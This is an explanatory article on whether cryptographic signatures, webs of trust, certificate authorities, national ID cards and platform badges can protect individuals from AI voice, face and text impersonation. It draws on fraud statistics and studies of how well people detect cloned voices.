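# Can cryptographic signatures protect individuals from AI impersonation?

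## What a digital signature proves and how AI impersonates a person

A digital signature is a short value that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone can use a second, published key to check the value against the message. The check fails if the message has changed at all, or if whoever produced the value did not have the secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, proposed the idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the first practical scheme, RSA, two years later. Today a phone checks a signature before it installs an update, and a browser checks several when it opens a secure website. Nearly all of those signatures come from companies, and few private people have ever knowingly signed a message this way.

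AI has given private people a reason to sign what they say. Software can now easily copy a person's voice, face and prose, so sounding like someone is weak evidence of being them. The problem has two parts that need different remedies. Targeted impersonation means pretending to be a particular real person, and signatures mainly address that. Mass fake accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, are many invented people run by one operator. For these, researchers have proposed personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person without revealing which one.

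### Making and checking a signature

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. A phone or computer generates a very large random number, the signing key, and calculates the public key from it. The calculation is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to reverse it. The owner keeps the signing key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it.

To sign a message, the software first puts it through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string (256 bits for the common function SHA-256) that changes unpredictably when any part of the input changes. It then combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature, which is 64 bytes long in the schemes used for most personal keys. The message itself stays readable.

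The verifier is the person or program that checks the signature and acts on the result. It hashes the message it received and checks whether the hash, the signature and the public key satisfy an equation. If they do, the signature is valid. The verifier never sees the signing key.

Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve signature, shows how that can work. It uses a curve whose points can be added together, and a fixed public point on it, B. The signing key is a whole number a, and the public key is the point A = aB, meaning B added to itself a times. To sign a message M, the software produces a one-time secret number r and calculates R = rB. It hashes R, A and M together to get a number h, and then calculates

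S = r + h·a

with the arithmetic wrapping around at a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair (R, S). The verifier works out h afresh and tests whether

S·B = R + h·A

A genuine signature passes because (r + ha)B is the same point as rB + h(aB). A forger who does not know a can pick any S and h and solve the equation for R. But h has to be the hash of R and the message, so changing R changes h, and the equation no longer holds.

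Cryptographers define the guarantee through a game. An attacker gets the public key and can request genuine signatures on as many messages as they like. They win if they can then produce a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. A scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) explains "negligible" in terms of the security parameter, a setting that determines such things as key size and is chosen so that any attack whose running time grows only polynomially with it almost never succeeds. Ed25519's designers aimed for a level at which the best attack they knew of needs about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about ten trillion years. That estimate rests on known attacks, not a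 proof, and weaknesses that AI has recently found in elliptic curves have raised doubts about it.

Nobody without the signing key can feasibly make a valid signature on a new message, however much they know about the key's owner. Each recording a person posts can improve a clone of their voice, but it doesn't make their signature easier to forge, because the signing key is a random number that contains no information about them.

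### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that this key signed these bytes. People tend to read more into it than that.

A valid signature does not show who holds the key. Anyone can generate a key pair in a few seconds and label it "Anna Kowalska", and every signature made with it will verify. Something else has to connect the public key to the real Anna, such as a friend who vouches for it, a certificate (a signed statement from an authority), or an entry in a trusted directory. This link is called the key binding, and an impostor who can corrupt it can impersonate Anna without forging a signature.

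A signature also does not show that a human wrote the message. Software signs whatever it receives, and an AI agent with access to its user's key can sign a thousand messages that the user never read. The signature can be valid even if the message is false.

A signature on "Yes, go ahead and send the money" remains valid next year, or when somebody copies it into a different conversation. An attacker can therefore replay a message the owner really did sign. To guard against this, careful designs put the date, the recipient and a one-time code inside the signed message.

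### Five forms of impersonation

The form of AI impersonation that gets the most attention is the cloned voice on a live call. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes the case of Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California. In May a man phoned her, claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter sobbing. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter had been at work all day. The security firm McAfee needed only three seconds of audio to produce a voice clone with an 85% match. Four of the six cloning products that Consumer Reports assessed in 2025 asked users only to tick a box attesting that they had the right to copy the voice. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission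 (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was still warning grandparents about such calls last month.

An impostor can also open a new account under a real person's name. In June 2025, someone impersonated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal, using the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor used AI-generated voice and text to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and did not use any of Rubio's own accounts.

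The audience for a fabricated public statement, whether a video, recording or quotation, has no one to question. In January 2024, an automated call imitating President Biden's voice told Democratic voters, estimated in the tens of thousands, not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, a magician made the audio for $150 on ElevenLabs, a service that sold voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

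AI can imitate a person's writing style without a recording of them. The trade publication SecureWorld describes attackers using chat tools to write emails with the tone, vocabulary and contextual detail of a particular company's leadership, typically to get an employee to pay a false invoice or change bank details.

Impersonation is hardest for a recipient to detect when it comes from a hijacked account, because the name, history and contact list are all real. In July 2020, before the current AI tools existed, attackers broke into Twitter's internal systems and posted a bitcoin scam from the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. Today a thief could also give a chatbot the account's old messages and have it carry on the conversations. If the phone or password the thief stole also gives access to the signing key, the thief can sign messages too.

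### How much fraud involves AI

The most specific official numbers come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which began to track AI separately in its 2025 report. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion lost.

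| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
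| Employment fraud | $363 million | almost $13 million | 4% |

Calls like the one to Del Mastro, which the FBI classes as distress scams, account for a little over $5 million, well under 1% of all AI-related losses. Investment fraud accounts for about 70% and works differently, using videos and voices of celebrities or executives to endorse a scheme to strangers. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but bore 39% of the losses, roughly $112,000 per complaint compared with $40,000 overall.

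These numbers are almost certainly too low. IC3 applied the AI label only when the victim mentioned AI, so it missed victims who never suspected a clone. The label may also have included some people who lost money in fake "AI trading" funds, which would inflate the numbers. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, can capture unreported crimes but still misses AI that victims didn't notice. It estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, and 12% of the scams that respondents described involved AI or a deepfake.

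The FTC (2026) counts imposters whether or not they use AI. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, and the FTC told Congress that there were over a million reports. More than half of the money went to people posing as businesses or government agencies. A private person's signing key would not help in those cases, because the bank or the tax office would have to do the signing.

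### Whether people can tell

Cryptography would be less necessary if listeners could reliably recognize cloned voices. To test whether they can, Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 speakers, each from two short clips. They then recruited 604 listeners and split them into two groups.

One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener gave that answer 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so the listeners were not answering "same person" to everything. The other group heard single clips and labeled each one real or AI-generated. They were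 right about 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%.

The larger and more recent experiment is *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* by Müller and Choong (2026). (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.) In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on real clips and on fakes from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in a similar game from 2021, but they correctly identified only 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7%. They caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, the kind a scammer can most easily buy. A software detector got 94.5% right overall, but such detectors often do worse on voice systems that were not in their training data.

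Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found the same distrust in a smaller study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Listeners called a set of real voices human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic AI voices. When the clips included clones of real people, listeners called the same recordings human 62% of the time and the clones human 58% of the time.

Faces are somewhat easier to judge than voices, at least in still images. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on real and synthetic faces and on real and cloned voices. Participants judged 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices correctly. For voices, their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

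The listeners in these studies were strangers to the speakers, and a parent hearing a fake of their own child may notice things that a stranger would miss. But most of these listeners knew that some clips were fake and could concentrate on spotting them, which Del Mastro could not. In the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup, an employee in Hong Kong did suspect a trick, but put the doubt aside after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues, and paid out about $25.6 million. Practice does not obviously help either. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who got feedback after every clip, went from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, while *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their performance.

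### Proving "I said this" and disproving "I said that"

Signatures can help most with the drop in trust in real recordings. If a daughter really has crashed the car, she needs her mother to believe the call. A valid signature from a key that her mother already associates with her proves that she said what her mother is hearing, and a voice clone cannot produce that signature.

It is much harder to use signatures to prove that a person did not say something. Suppose a video appears in which a mayor insults her constituents. It carries no signature, but neither do most of the things she has really said. The missing signature is evidence of a fake only if she signs all her public statements and the audience knows it, and even then she might have made the remarks when she thought nobody was recording. She can sign a denial, but that proves only that the denial is hers, not that the video is fake.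 A dishonest mayor can also disown a genuine recording by pointing out that she never signed it.

Deepfakes can also keep some of their influence on viewers who have been warned that the videos are fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports this effect in experiments where participants judged whether a man in a video was guilty of a crime.

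Watermarking instead hides a statistical signal in what an AI model produces. According to Song and Shahabi's analysis, a watermark can establish that a text came from a particular provider's model. That would help the mayor if the forger had used a watermarked model and left the signal intact. An unmarked model leaves no signal to find, so a missing watermark is not evidence that a human wrote or said the content.

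### What has to hold for a signature to help

If Del Mastro's daughter had owned a signing key, it could have protected her mother from the impostor's call only if five conditions had all been met. The matching public key would have had to be tied to the daughter, so that her mother's phone knew which key to expect (binding). The daughter would have had to keep control of the signing key, despite lost phones and stolen passwords (custody). Her phone would have had to sign her calls or messages, and the signature would have had to stay intact across the telephone network (attachment). Del Mastro's phone would have had to check for the signature, and she would have had to treat its absence as a reason to hang up, even with a man shouting at her and a voice she knew crying in the background (checking). Finally, the impostor would have had to be unable to calculate the daughter's signing key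 from her public one (sound mathematics).

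## Webs of trust: people vouching for each other's keys

The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991 so that individuals could encrypt and sign their own email. Users needed to know whose key was whose, and Zimmermann did not want them to depend on a central authority, so he had them vouch for each other's keys. After checking that a key belongs to Anna, a user signs it, and anyone who trusts that user can accept the key without meeting Anna. Together these signatures form a web of trust. PGP's format later became an open standard, OpenPGP, and GnuPG is the best-known free program that implements it.

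### Signing someone's key

Suppose Ben has downloaded a public key labeled "Anna Kowalska" from a key server, a public database of keys, and wants to know if it is hers. His software calculates the key's fingerprint, a hash that is usually 40 characters long. When they meet, Anna reads out her key's fingerprint, and if the two match, Ben has the right key. If he doesn't know her well, he may also ask to see her passport. He then uses his signing key to sign her public key together with her user ID, normally a name and an email address, and uploads the signature to the server. Some conferences hold keysigning parties, where dozens of people do this in one sitting.

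Ben can record how carefully he checked, using the levels from 0 to 3 listed in GnuPG's *How to change the configuration*. Level 3 means an extensive check, which could involve comparing fingerprints in person, inspecting a passport and exchanging emails with the address on the key. Level 2 means a casual check, level 1 means no check, and level 0 leaves this unspecified. Signers decide what "casual" and "extensive" mean. By default GnuPG gives every new signature level 0, and it always counts level 0 signatures when it works out whether a key is valid. Someone who relies on Ben's signature therefore often can't tell whether he checked at all.

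### How GnuPG decides that a key is valid

GnuPG separates the question of whether a key belongs to the person named on it from how far the user trusts that person to check other people's keys. The program calculates the answer to the first. The user has to answer the second by hand for each person, and that answer stays on their own computer.

A key is valid for Alice if she has signed it herself. It is also valid if one person she trusts fully has signed it, or three people she trusts marginally. The signers' keys must be valid too, and the chain of signatures from Alice to the key can have at most five links. These numbers are defaults that she can change.

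Goutte-Gattat (2017) wrote a test for GnuPG that illustrates the rules. Alice has signed Bobby's key. Bobby has signed the keys of Carol, David and Frank, who have each signed Grace's.

| What Alice has told GnuPG | Keys of Carol, David and Frank | Grace's key |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whom she trusts | Not valid | Not valid |
| She trusts Bobby fully | Valid | Not valid |
| She also trusts Carol and David marginally | Valid | Not valid: two marginal vouches, and it needs three |
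| She also trusts Frank marginally | Valid | Valid |

If Alice then cuts the maximum chain length from five to two, Grace's key fails again, because it is three signatures away from her.

Suppose an impostor makes a second key with Grace's name on it and has a thousand invented people sign it. Those signatures don't make the key valid for Alice, because she has never told GnuPG to trust any of the signers. Ulrich, Holz and colleagues thought large attacks of this kind unlikely for that reason (*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, 2011). But Alice trusts Bobby fully, so if he carelessly signs the fake key, it becomes valid for her.

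Long chains require Alice to trust people she may not know. Shaw (2009), in *the "pgp" trust model*, describes a chain of six people, from Alice to Gloria, in which each person has signed the next one's key. Gloria's key is valid for Alice only if Alice has given full trust to all four people in between, and she may have met only the first of them. A participant in *disjunct paths*, a 2005 exchange on a GnuPG mailing list, wrote that "as you get further and further away, you just don't know the people".

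### How many people the web connected

Ulrich and colleagues downloaded the key servers' database as it stood in December 2009 and analyzed it as a network. Of its 2,725,504 keys, only 325,410 were still valid and had a valid signature linking them to another key. The largest group in which every key had a chain to every other contained 44,952 keys, less than 2% of the total. Owners of those keys could also follow chains to about 92,000 keys outside the group. Most other people who had uploaded a key could verify very few strangers, or none.

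Keys inside the large group were better connected, though less so than the headline result suggests. The paper concludes that about 40,000 of the 45,000 keys were reachable within GnuPG's five steps, but that is roughly what the best-placed key could reach. Three quarters of the keys could reach 30,500 or fewer within five steps, and only about 3,300 or fewer within three. Even these figures are upper limits, because they assume that the user trusts everybody along the way. Most keys in the group also had only one or two signatures from other members, so the rule of three marginal vouches could rarely help them, and their validity depended on a single fully trusted person.

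The web did reflect real acquaintance. In up to about 40% of the network's clusters, depending on the method, the signatures were made within 30 days of each other, as they would be at a keysigning party. The web was also hard to break. After the researchers removed the 240 best-connected keys, about 40,000 were still mutually connected. A few organizations signed keys in bulk, much as the certificate authorities behind secure websites do. One, the German publisher Heise, had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of those were in the large group, mostly because the other owners had never signed anyone else's key.

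### The flooding of the key servers

Those numbers are 17 years old, and in 2019 an attack made the public web even harder to use. The main network of key servers, SKS, let anyone add a signature to anyone's key so that Ben, for example, could vouch for Anna. But Gillmor (2023) explains in *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores* that a stranger could add a signature with any content, and that the servers never deleted anything.

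In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers flooded the keys of two prominent OpenPGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, with junk signatures. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor counted about 55,000 of them on his key, totaling 17 megabytes, and more than twice as much data on Hansen's. GnuPG could usually no longer import Gillmor's key from the servers. On a computer that already had the flooded key, checking one of his signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time instead of the usual less than one. In *SKS Keyserver network attack*, Hansen warned that anyone who imported a flooded key would very likely break their OpenPGP installation.

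The attackers made Gillmor's real key unusable without forging anything in his name. They also interfered with revocation, because people who could not refresh his key could not learn that he had canceled it. This would help an impostor who had stolen a key.

A new server, keys.openpgp.org, had opened shortly before. It emails the address on a key to confirm that the key's owner controls that address, and it publishes other people's signatures only if the owner has specifically approved them. GnuPG now discards other people's signatures by default when it fetches a key from most servers. In *Signed GPG keys and keyservers* (2019), a blogger describes signing friends' keys and finding that the new signatures had vanished after everyone downloaded the keys again. Vouches still work if people send them to each other or post them on a group's website, but a stranger can no longer count on finding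 a chain of them on a public server.

### What AI does to vouching

When Ben signs Anna's key, he is saying that he believes it belongs to someone with the name and email address listed on it. He isn't vouching for her honesty, and nothing stops her from having ten keys.

AI mostly threatens the step where Ben checks that a key is Anna's. Suppose he gets an email saying "I lost my laptop, here is my new key", and then a call in which Anna's voice reads out the fingerprint. For PGP's first users, a familiar voice was a sensible test. A voice clone can now read out the fingerprint's 40 characters just as well, and the listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues usually took a clone for the real speaker. Ben is much safer if he makes the call himself, to a number he has had for years, because the impostor would then need to control Anna's phone line too. He is safest if he waits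 to check the fingerprint until they meet.

Invented people are a different problem because no real person exists who could object. The best-known example is the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report by the Linux Foundation's LF Decentralized Trust, describes how a fictitious developer called "Jia Tan", most likely working for a state, spent two years earning the position of maintainer. Jia Tan then released versions that contained a hidden back door and had valid signatures from Jia Tan's own PGP key.

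That took patience but no AI. With software agents that can write good code and friendly emails, one operator could now run many such contributors at once, with far less patience. This weakens the argument from 2011 that Alice would never trust "strange" entities, because a colleague who has been helpful online for a year does not seem strange. The impostor still has to win over real people one at a time, and a persona with no body cannot get a signature from anyone who signs keys only after meeting their owners.

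Most victims of AI impersonation are not in a position to use a web of trust. To check a signed message from President Biden, a New Hampshire voter would have needed a chain of people leading to the White House, and would have had to decide how much to trust each of them. Most people have no OpenPGP key, and later user studies found that those who tried the software often struggled with it.

### Where it works

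Deborah Del Mastro would not have needed a chain, because she could have compared fingerprints with her daughter in person. Small groups whose members meet get most of the benefit of vouching with little effort. Ulrich and colleagues concluded that the web was probably quite effective in small neighborhoods, particularly among people who sign often. In the mailing-list discussion *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org*, Teemu Likonen (2019) defended the new server by arguing that the web of trust generally works only in tight communities that can really verify each other's keys, and that these communities can share the keys themselves.

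The developers of the Linux kernel are the most prominent of those communities. After a 2011 break-in at kernel.org, which distributes the kernel, Anvin's *kernel.org status* (2011) asked developers to sign each other's keys so that the site could re-establish who they were. Today a developer needs signatures from two others to join the collection of keys, which Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation maintains by hand.

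Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was lukewarm about signatures at the time. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, he had checked a few of them after the break-in, but he was most reassured by reading people's emails and code changes and seeing that they behaved as he expected. That was reasonable in 2011, but language models can now imitate how a colleague writes, so the keys matter more than they did then.

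The Linux Foundation wants to replace this web. LF Decentralized Trust objects that it works only if the list of who has signed whose key is public, and that manual signing does not scale to thousands of projects. A public list of who knows whom also helps an impostor choose whom to impersonate. The proposed replacement uses digital relationship credentials that two people exchange by phone app, linked to an identifier that stays the same when a key changes. At a trial event in February 2026, 200 attendees made over 650 such connections in a day. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), the abstract of a talk for an October conference of Linux developers, describes the system as ready for kernel.org to adopt.

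According to GnuPG's manual, even security-conscious users rarely keep up a web of trust thoroughly. Many rely instead on trust on first use, in which the software remembers the first key it sees for an email address and warns if a different one appears later. That would catch an impostor who uses a new key after the software has recorded the real person's key, but it can't verify the first message.

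### Keybase: vouching by account

Keybase, which launched in 2014, tied keys to social media accounts that people already recognized. Anna would sign a statement that she controlled a Twitter account and post it there. Her friends' software would fetch the post and check the signature against her Keybase key. If she linked several accounts this way, someone who knew her from only one of them could find her real profiles on the others. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in security, presented this as a way to tell a friend from an impersonator on a chat platform.

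With Keybase, Anna did not need a keysigning party or introducers. An impostor with a look-alike account could also make a Keybase profile, but could not link it to accounts that Anna controlled. The check depended on the security of those accounts, because a thief who had taken over one of them could post a new proof from it. Keybase also kept a signed public log of its directory, so that tampering would leave traces.

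Keybase's technique worked, but it depended on one company continuing to maintain it. The service had 407,163 users in August 2019, according to Archive Team's *Keybase*, a wiki page by volunteers who preserve websites. Zoom (2020) announced in May 2020 that it had bought the company, chiefly to have its engineers build encryption for video meetings. The social network Mastodon later removed its support for Keybase proofs, explaining that development had "stalled entirely" since the sale.

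### Vouching lists for open-source projects

Vouching came back in 2026 because of AI, in a form that uses no personal keys. Open-source projects invite strangers to submit code changes, and AI tools now mass-produce plausible but worthless ones. In February, Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released a tool called Vouch. He argued that projects could once trust newcomers by default because contributing took effort, and that AI had removed this barrier.

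A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file listing the accounts that its trusted members have vouched for or "denounced". People who are not on the list can't contribute. Each project sets its own standard for vouching, and Hashimoto hopes that projects with similar values will share their lists and so extend their decisions to one another. The file names accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub. It doesn't tie people to cryptographic keys, which PGP users worked hard to do, so a thief who takes over a vouched account also gains its trusted status.

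Sharing the lists brings back the problem of long chains. Within weeks, rosslazer had built a crawler, described in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, that collects the public lists and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The planned next step was to approve contributors automatically based on that score. GnuPG requires Alice to decide whose judgment she trusts, but an automatic score would make that decision for her, and someone who patiently ran many fake contributors could try to raise their scores.

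Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that restricting newcomers reduces the volume of bad submissions but doesn't solve the trust problem. The malicious releases of XZ Utils and of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through JavaScript packages, came from accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang would prefer more code reviewers and tighter control over who can publish code. Some projects have stopped vouching for outsiders altogether. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the drawing tool tldraw and a project called Flue now refuse all outside code and have their own AI agents write the changes.

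## Keys vouched for by governments, companies and domain names

In a web of trust, Alice has to judge each person who vouches for a key. Most people would rather leave that to an institution. A government can vouch that a key belongs to a citizen, a social network can vouch for an account, and the domain name system can connect an account to a website. Any of these can help Alice check a stranger's key, which a friend's vouching rarely does, but they establish quite different things about the person behind the key.

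### What a certificate authority does

Suppose Anna wants a certificate. Her card, phone or computer generates a key pair, and she sends the public key to a certificate authority, an organization that checks identities and vouches for keys. She signs the request with her new signing key to show that she holds it. The authority checks that she is Anna Kowalska, perhaps by looking at her passport in person. It then creates the certificate, a short file with her name, her public key, a serial number and an expiry date, and signs it with its own signing key. Anna can attach the certificate to anything she signs.

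Ben has never met Anna, but his software came with a list of authorities and their public keys. The software checks Anna's certificate with the key of the authority that issued it, then checks her message with the key the certificate contains. Ben doesn't need a chain of friends, but he has to trust every authority on the list, which he has probably never seen.

If Anna loses her card, the authority cancels her certificate. It can't recall the copies other people hold, so it publishes a signed list of canceled serial numbers or runs a service that reports whether a given certificate is still good. Signatures she made before the cancellation can stay valid if a trusted timestamp shows when she made them, since a thief could otherwise backdate new ones.

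Any authority on the list can put any name on any key. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created false certificates for Google and hundreds of other websites, and someone used the Google one to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. Authorities now record website certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a false one. Syverson and Gerakines (2026) point out in *Onions in the ATmosphere* that the logs reveal a false certificate only after it has been issued, and only if somebody checks. People's certificates have no such general log, so Anna might never learn that another authority had issued one in her name.

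### Estonia's ID card

Estonia has relied on personal certificates longer and more heavily than almost any other country. The chip in its national ID card holds one key pair for logging in and another for signing, each with its own PIN. To sign a contract, the cardholder puts the card in a reader, selects the file and types the signing PIN. By late 2017, marriages, divorces and real-estate transactions were the only state services that Estonians could not use online, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), by the country's Information System Authority (RIA). Close to 5,000 public and private services used the card, and for most of them RIA no longer considered visiting in person and signing by hand an acceptable alternative.

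That made a flaw in the chip a national problem. The cards used RSA, in which the signing key comes from two secret prime numbers, p and q, and the public key contains their product, N. The scheme is safe as long as nobody can work out p and q from N. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that a smart card chip struggles to generate primes of the necessary size, about 1,024 bits each, so manufacturers look for ways to speed it up. Infineon, which made the chip, used only primes of the form

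p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and only k and a are random. This left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. An attacker could guess part of the pattern and then use a technique by the mathematician Don Coppersmith to recover the rest of p. The researchers who found the flaw named it ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". They estimated that breaking a key of the size used in the Estonian cards would take at most about 140 years of processor time, or roughly $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. Few thieves would pay that to imitate an ordinary person, but it is cheap if the target is a minister, and the attacker would never have to touch the card.

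The researchers told RIA about the flaw on 30 August 2017. An attack starts from the public key, so the government closed its public database of keys (The Register, *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards*, 2017). RIA later put the number of vulnerable cards at around 800,000, in a country of 1.3 million people. Replacing them all would have taken too long, but the cards also contained code for other kinds of cryptography, so engineers wrote an update that moved them to elliptic-curve keys. People could install it at home with a card reader or at a police service point.

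The update came out on 25 October, and there were technical problems in the first days. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. A month later, 327,000 cardholders had renewed theirs, and the authorities planned to revoke the rest on 1 April 2018. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says services kept running because cards could be updated remotely and because Estonia suspended certificates, whereas other countries revoked them. At least a billion chips worldwide had the flaw, including some in identity documents in Spain, Austria and Taiwan. RIA also found that neither the vendor nor the international notification systems had alerted Estonia.

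A second fault arose in manufacturing. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, the secret keys of more than 70,000 cards were generated outside the chip and then copied onto it, reportedly to avoid long queues. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing. If a signing key has existed outside the chip, someone else may have a copy, and neither Anna nor Ben could detect that from a certificate.

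### The European wallet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), as amended in 2024, requires each member state to offer residents at least one digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores official identity data and lets its user sign electronically. The app must be free for individuals, and nobody may lose access to services or work for not using it.

The law also entitles every individual to make qualified electronic signatures with the wallet, by default and free of charge. "Qualified" means that an approved device makes the signature and that a government-supervised authority issues the certificate. Such a signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one across the EU. Countries may limit the free signatures to "non-professional purposes". The meaning of this phrase is unclear, and *The EU digital identity wallet* (2024), by the Cloud Signature Consortium,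 an industry group, complains about this. A mother's message to her son is clearly non-professional, but a mayor's statement to her constituents or a freelance journalist's posts may not be.

The deadline is 24 December 2026, and almost every country will miss it. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted only three that had delivered. In late October, the tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* listed Denmark, France and Italy as in production. All three were awaiting formal EU notification, and Denmark's app still lacked some required functions. Liang (2026) reported in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* that Romania launched an app called ROWallet in September. Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027. Even Estonia is behind. RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI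 Wallet)* describes a tender that opened in May and could take about a year to produce a contract. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cited a senior Latvian official as saying that practically no country would be on time. The European Commission is still developing the certification requirements.

### Signing a post or a voice note

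EU law allows these signatures on more than contracts. The regulation defines an electronic document as any content in electronic form, including sound and video recordings, so Anna could sign a voice note and give it the same legal force as a signed lease.

Doing so is awkward. With an Estonian card, Anna would record the note, save it as a file, open the signing software, choose the file and enter her PIN. The software would pack the recording and the signature together in a container file. Ben would need compatible software to open it, and a chat app would show him an attachment instead of a play button. If he saved the recording by itself and forwarded it, the signature would stay behind. For a public post she would have even less to work with, because social networks have no field where a reader's app would look for a qualified signature. (Photos and videos have a separate system, Content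 Credentials, with certificates of its own.)

The signature also reveals personal information. An Estonian certificate contains the holder's national personal code, which includes their date of birth, and anyone who receives the signed file can read it. People sign contracts with parties who need those details anyway, but few would want them attached to every post. The regulation allows certificates that carry only a pseudonym, which protects Anna's privacy but gives a stranger much less information about who she is. Even a legal name may not be enough to identify her, since there are many Anna Kowalskas and Ben probably doesn't know his friend's personal code. Anna also may not want a passing remark to bind her like a signed contract.

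The regulation requires wallets to let two people authenticate each other and exchange identity data directly, but it doesn't specify whether this has to work at a distance. If it worked during a phone call, a parent in Deborah Del Mastro's position could ask the caller for proof of identity that a scammer using a cloned voice couldn't supply.

### Badges on social networks

A badge next to an account name is the most familiar form of verification. It usually involves no key that belongs to the user. The company records in its own database that it has checked the account, and displays the badge. Nobody can test the badge outside the company's app, and anyone can add one to a fake screenshot.

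Twitter's blue check originally meant that the company had confirmed who ran a well-known account. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, it began to sell the check for $8 a month without confirming buyers' identities. Within two days, accounts with blue checks were posing as the basketball player LeBron James, former president George W. Bush and the drugmaker Eli Lilly. The fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was now free. Twitter suspended sales and resumed them a month later.

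The service, now called X, still sells the check. A subscriber needs a profile picture, a display name and a phone number, according to Android Central's *The EU just slapped X with a €120 million fine*. The European Commission imposed the fine in December 2025, partly because X had suggested to users that it had verified accounts when it had not meaningfully done so. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the Commission accepted that platforms don't have to verify anyone, but held that they may not falsely claim to have done so. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organization BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue that the confusion persists because X changed the badge's meaning but kept its appearance. BSS reported in July 2026, in *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, that the EU had accepted a corrective plan from X. The company is still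 contesting the fine in court, with the US government's support.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has two badges. One comes with a paid subscription, for which Meta asks for government-issued ID and, in some regions, a video selfie. Meta added the other, which is free, in July 2026. Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) describes the free badge as a sign that there is a real person behind a profile. To get it, the user records a short video selfie, which Meta compares with the photos already on the profile.

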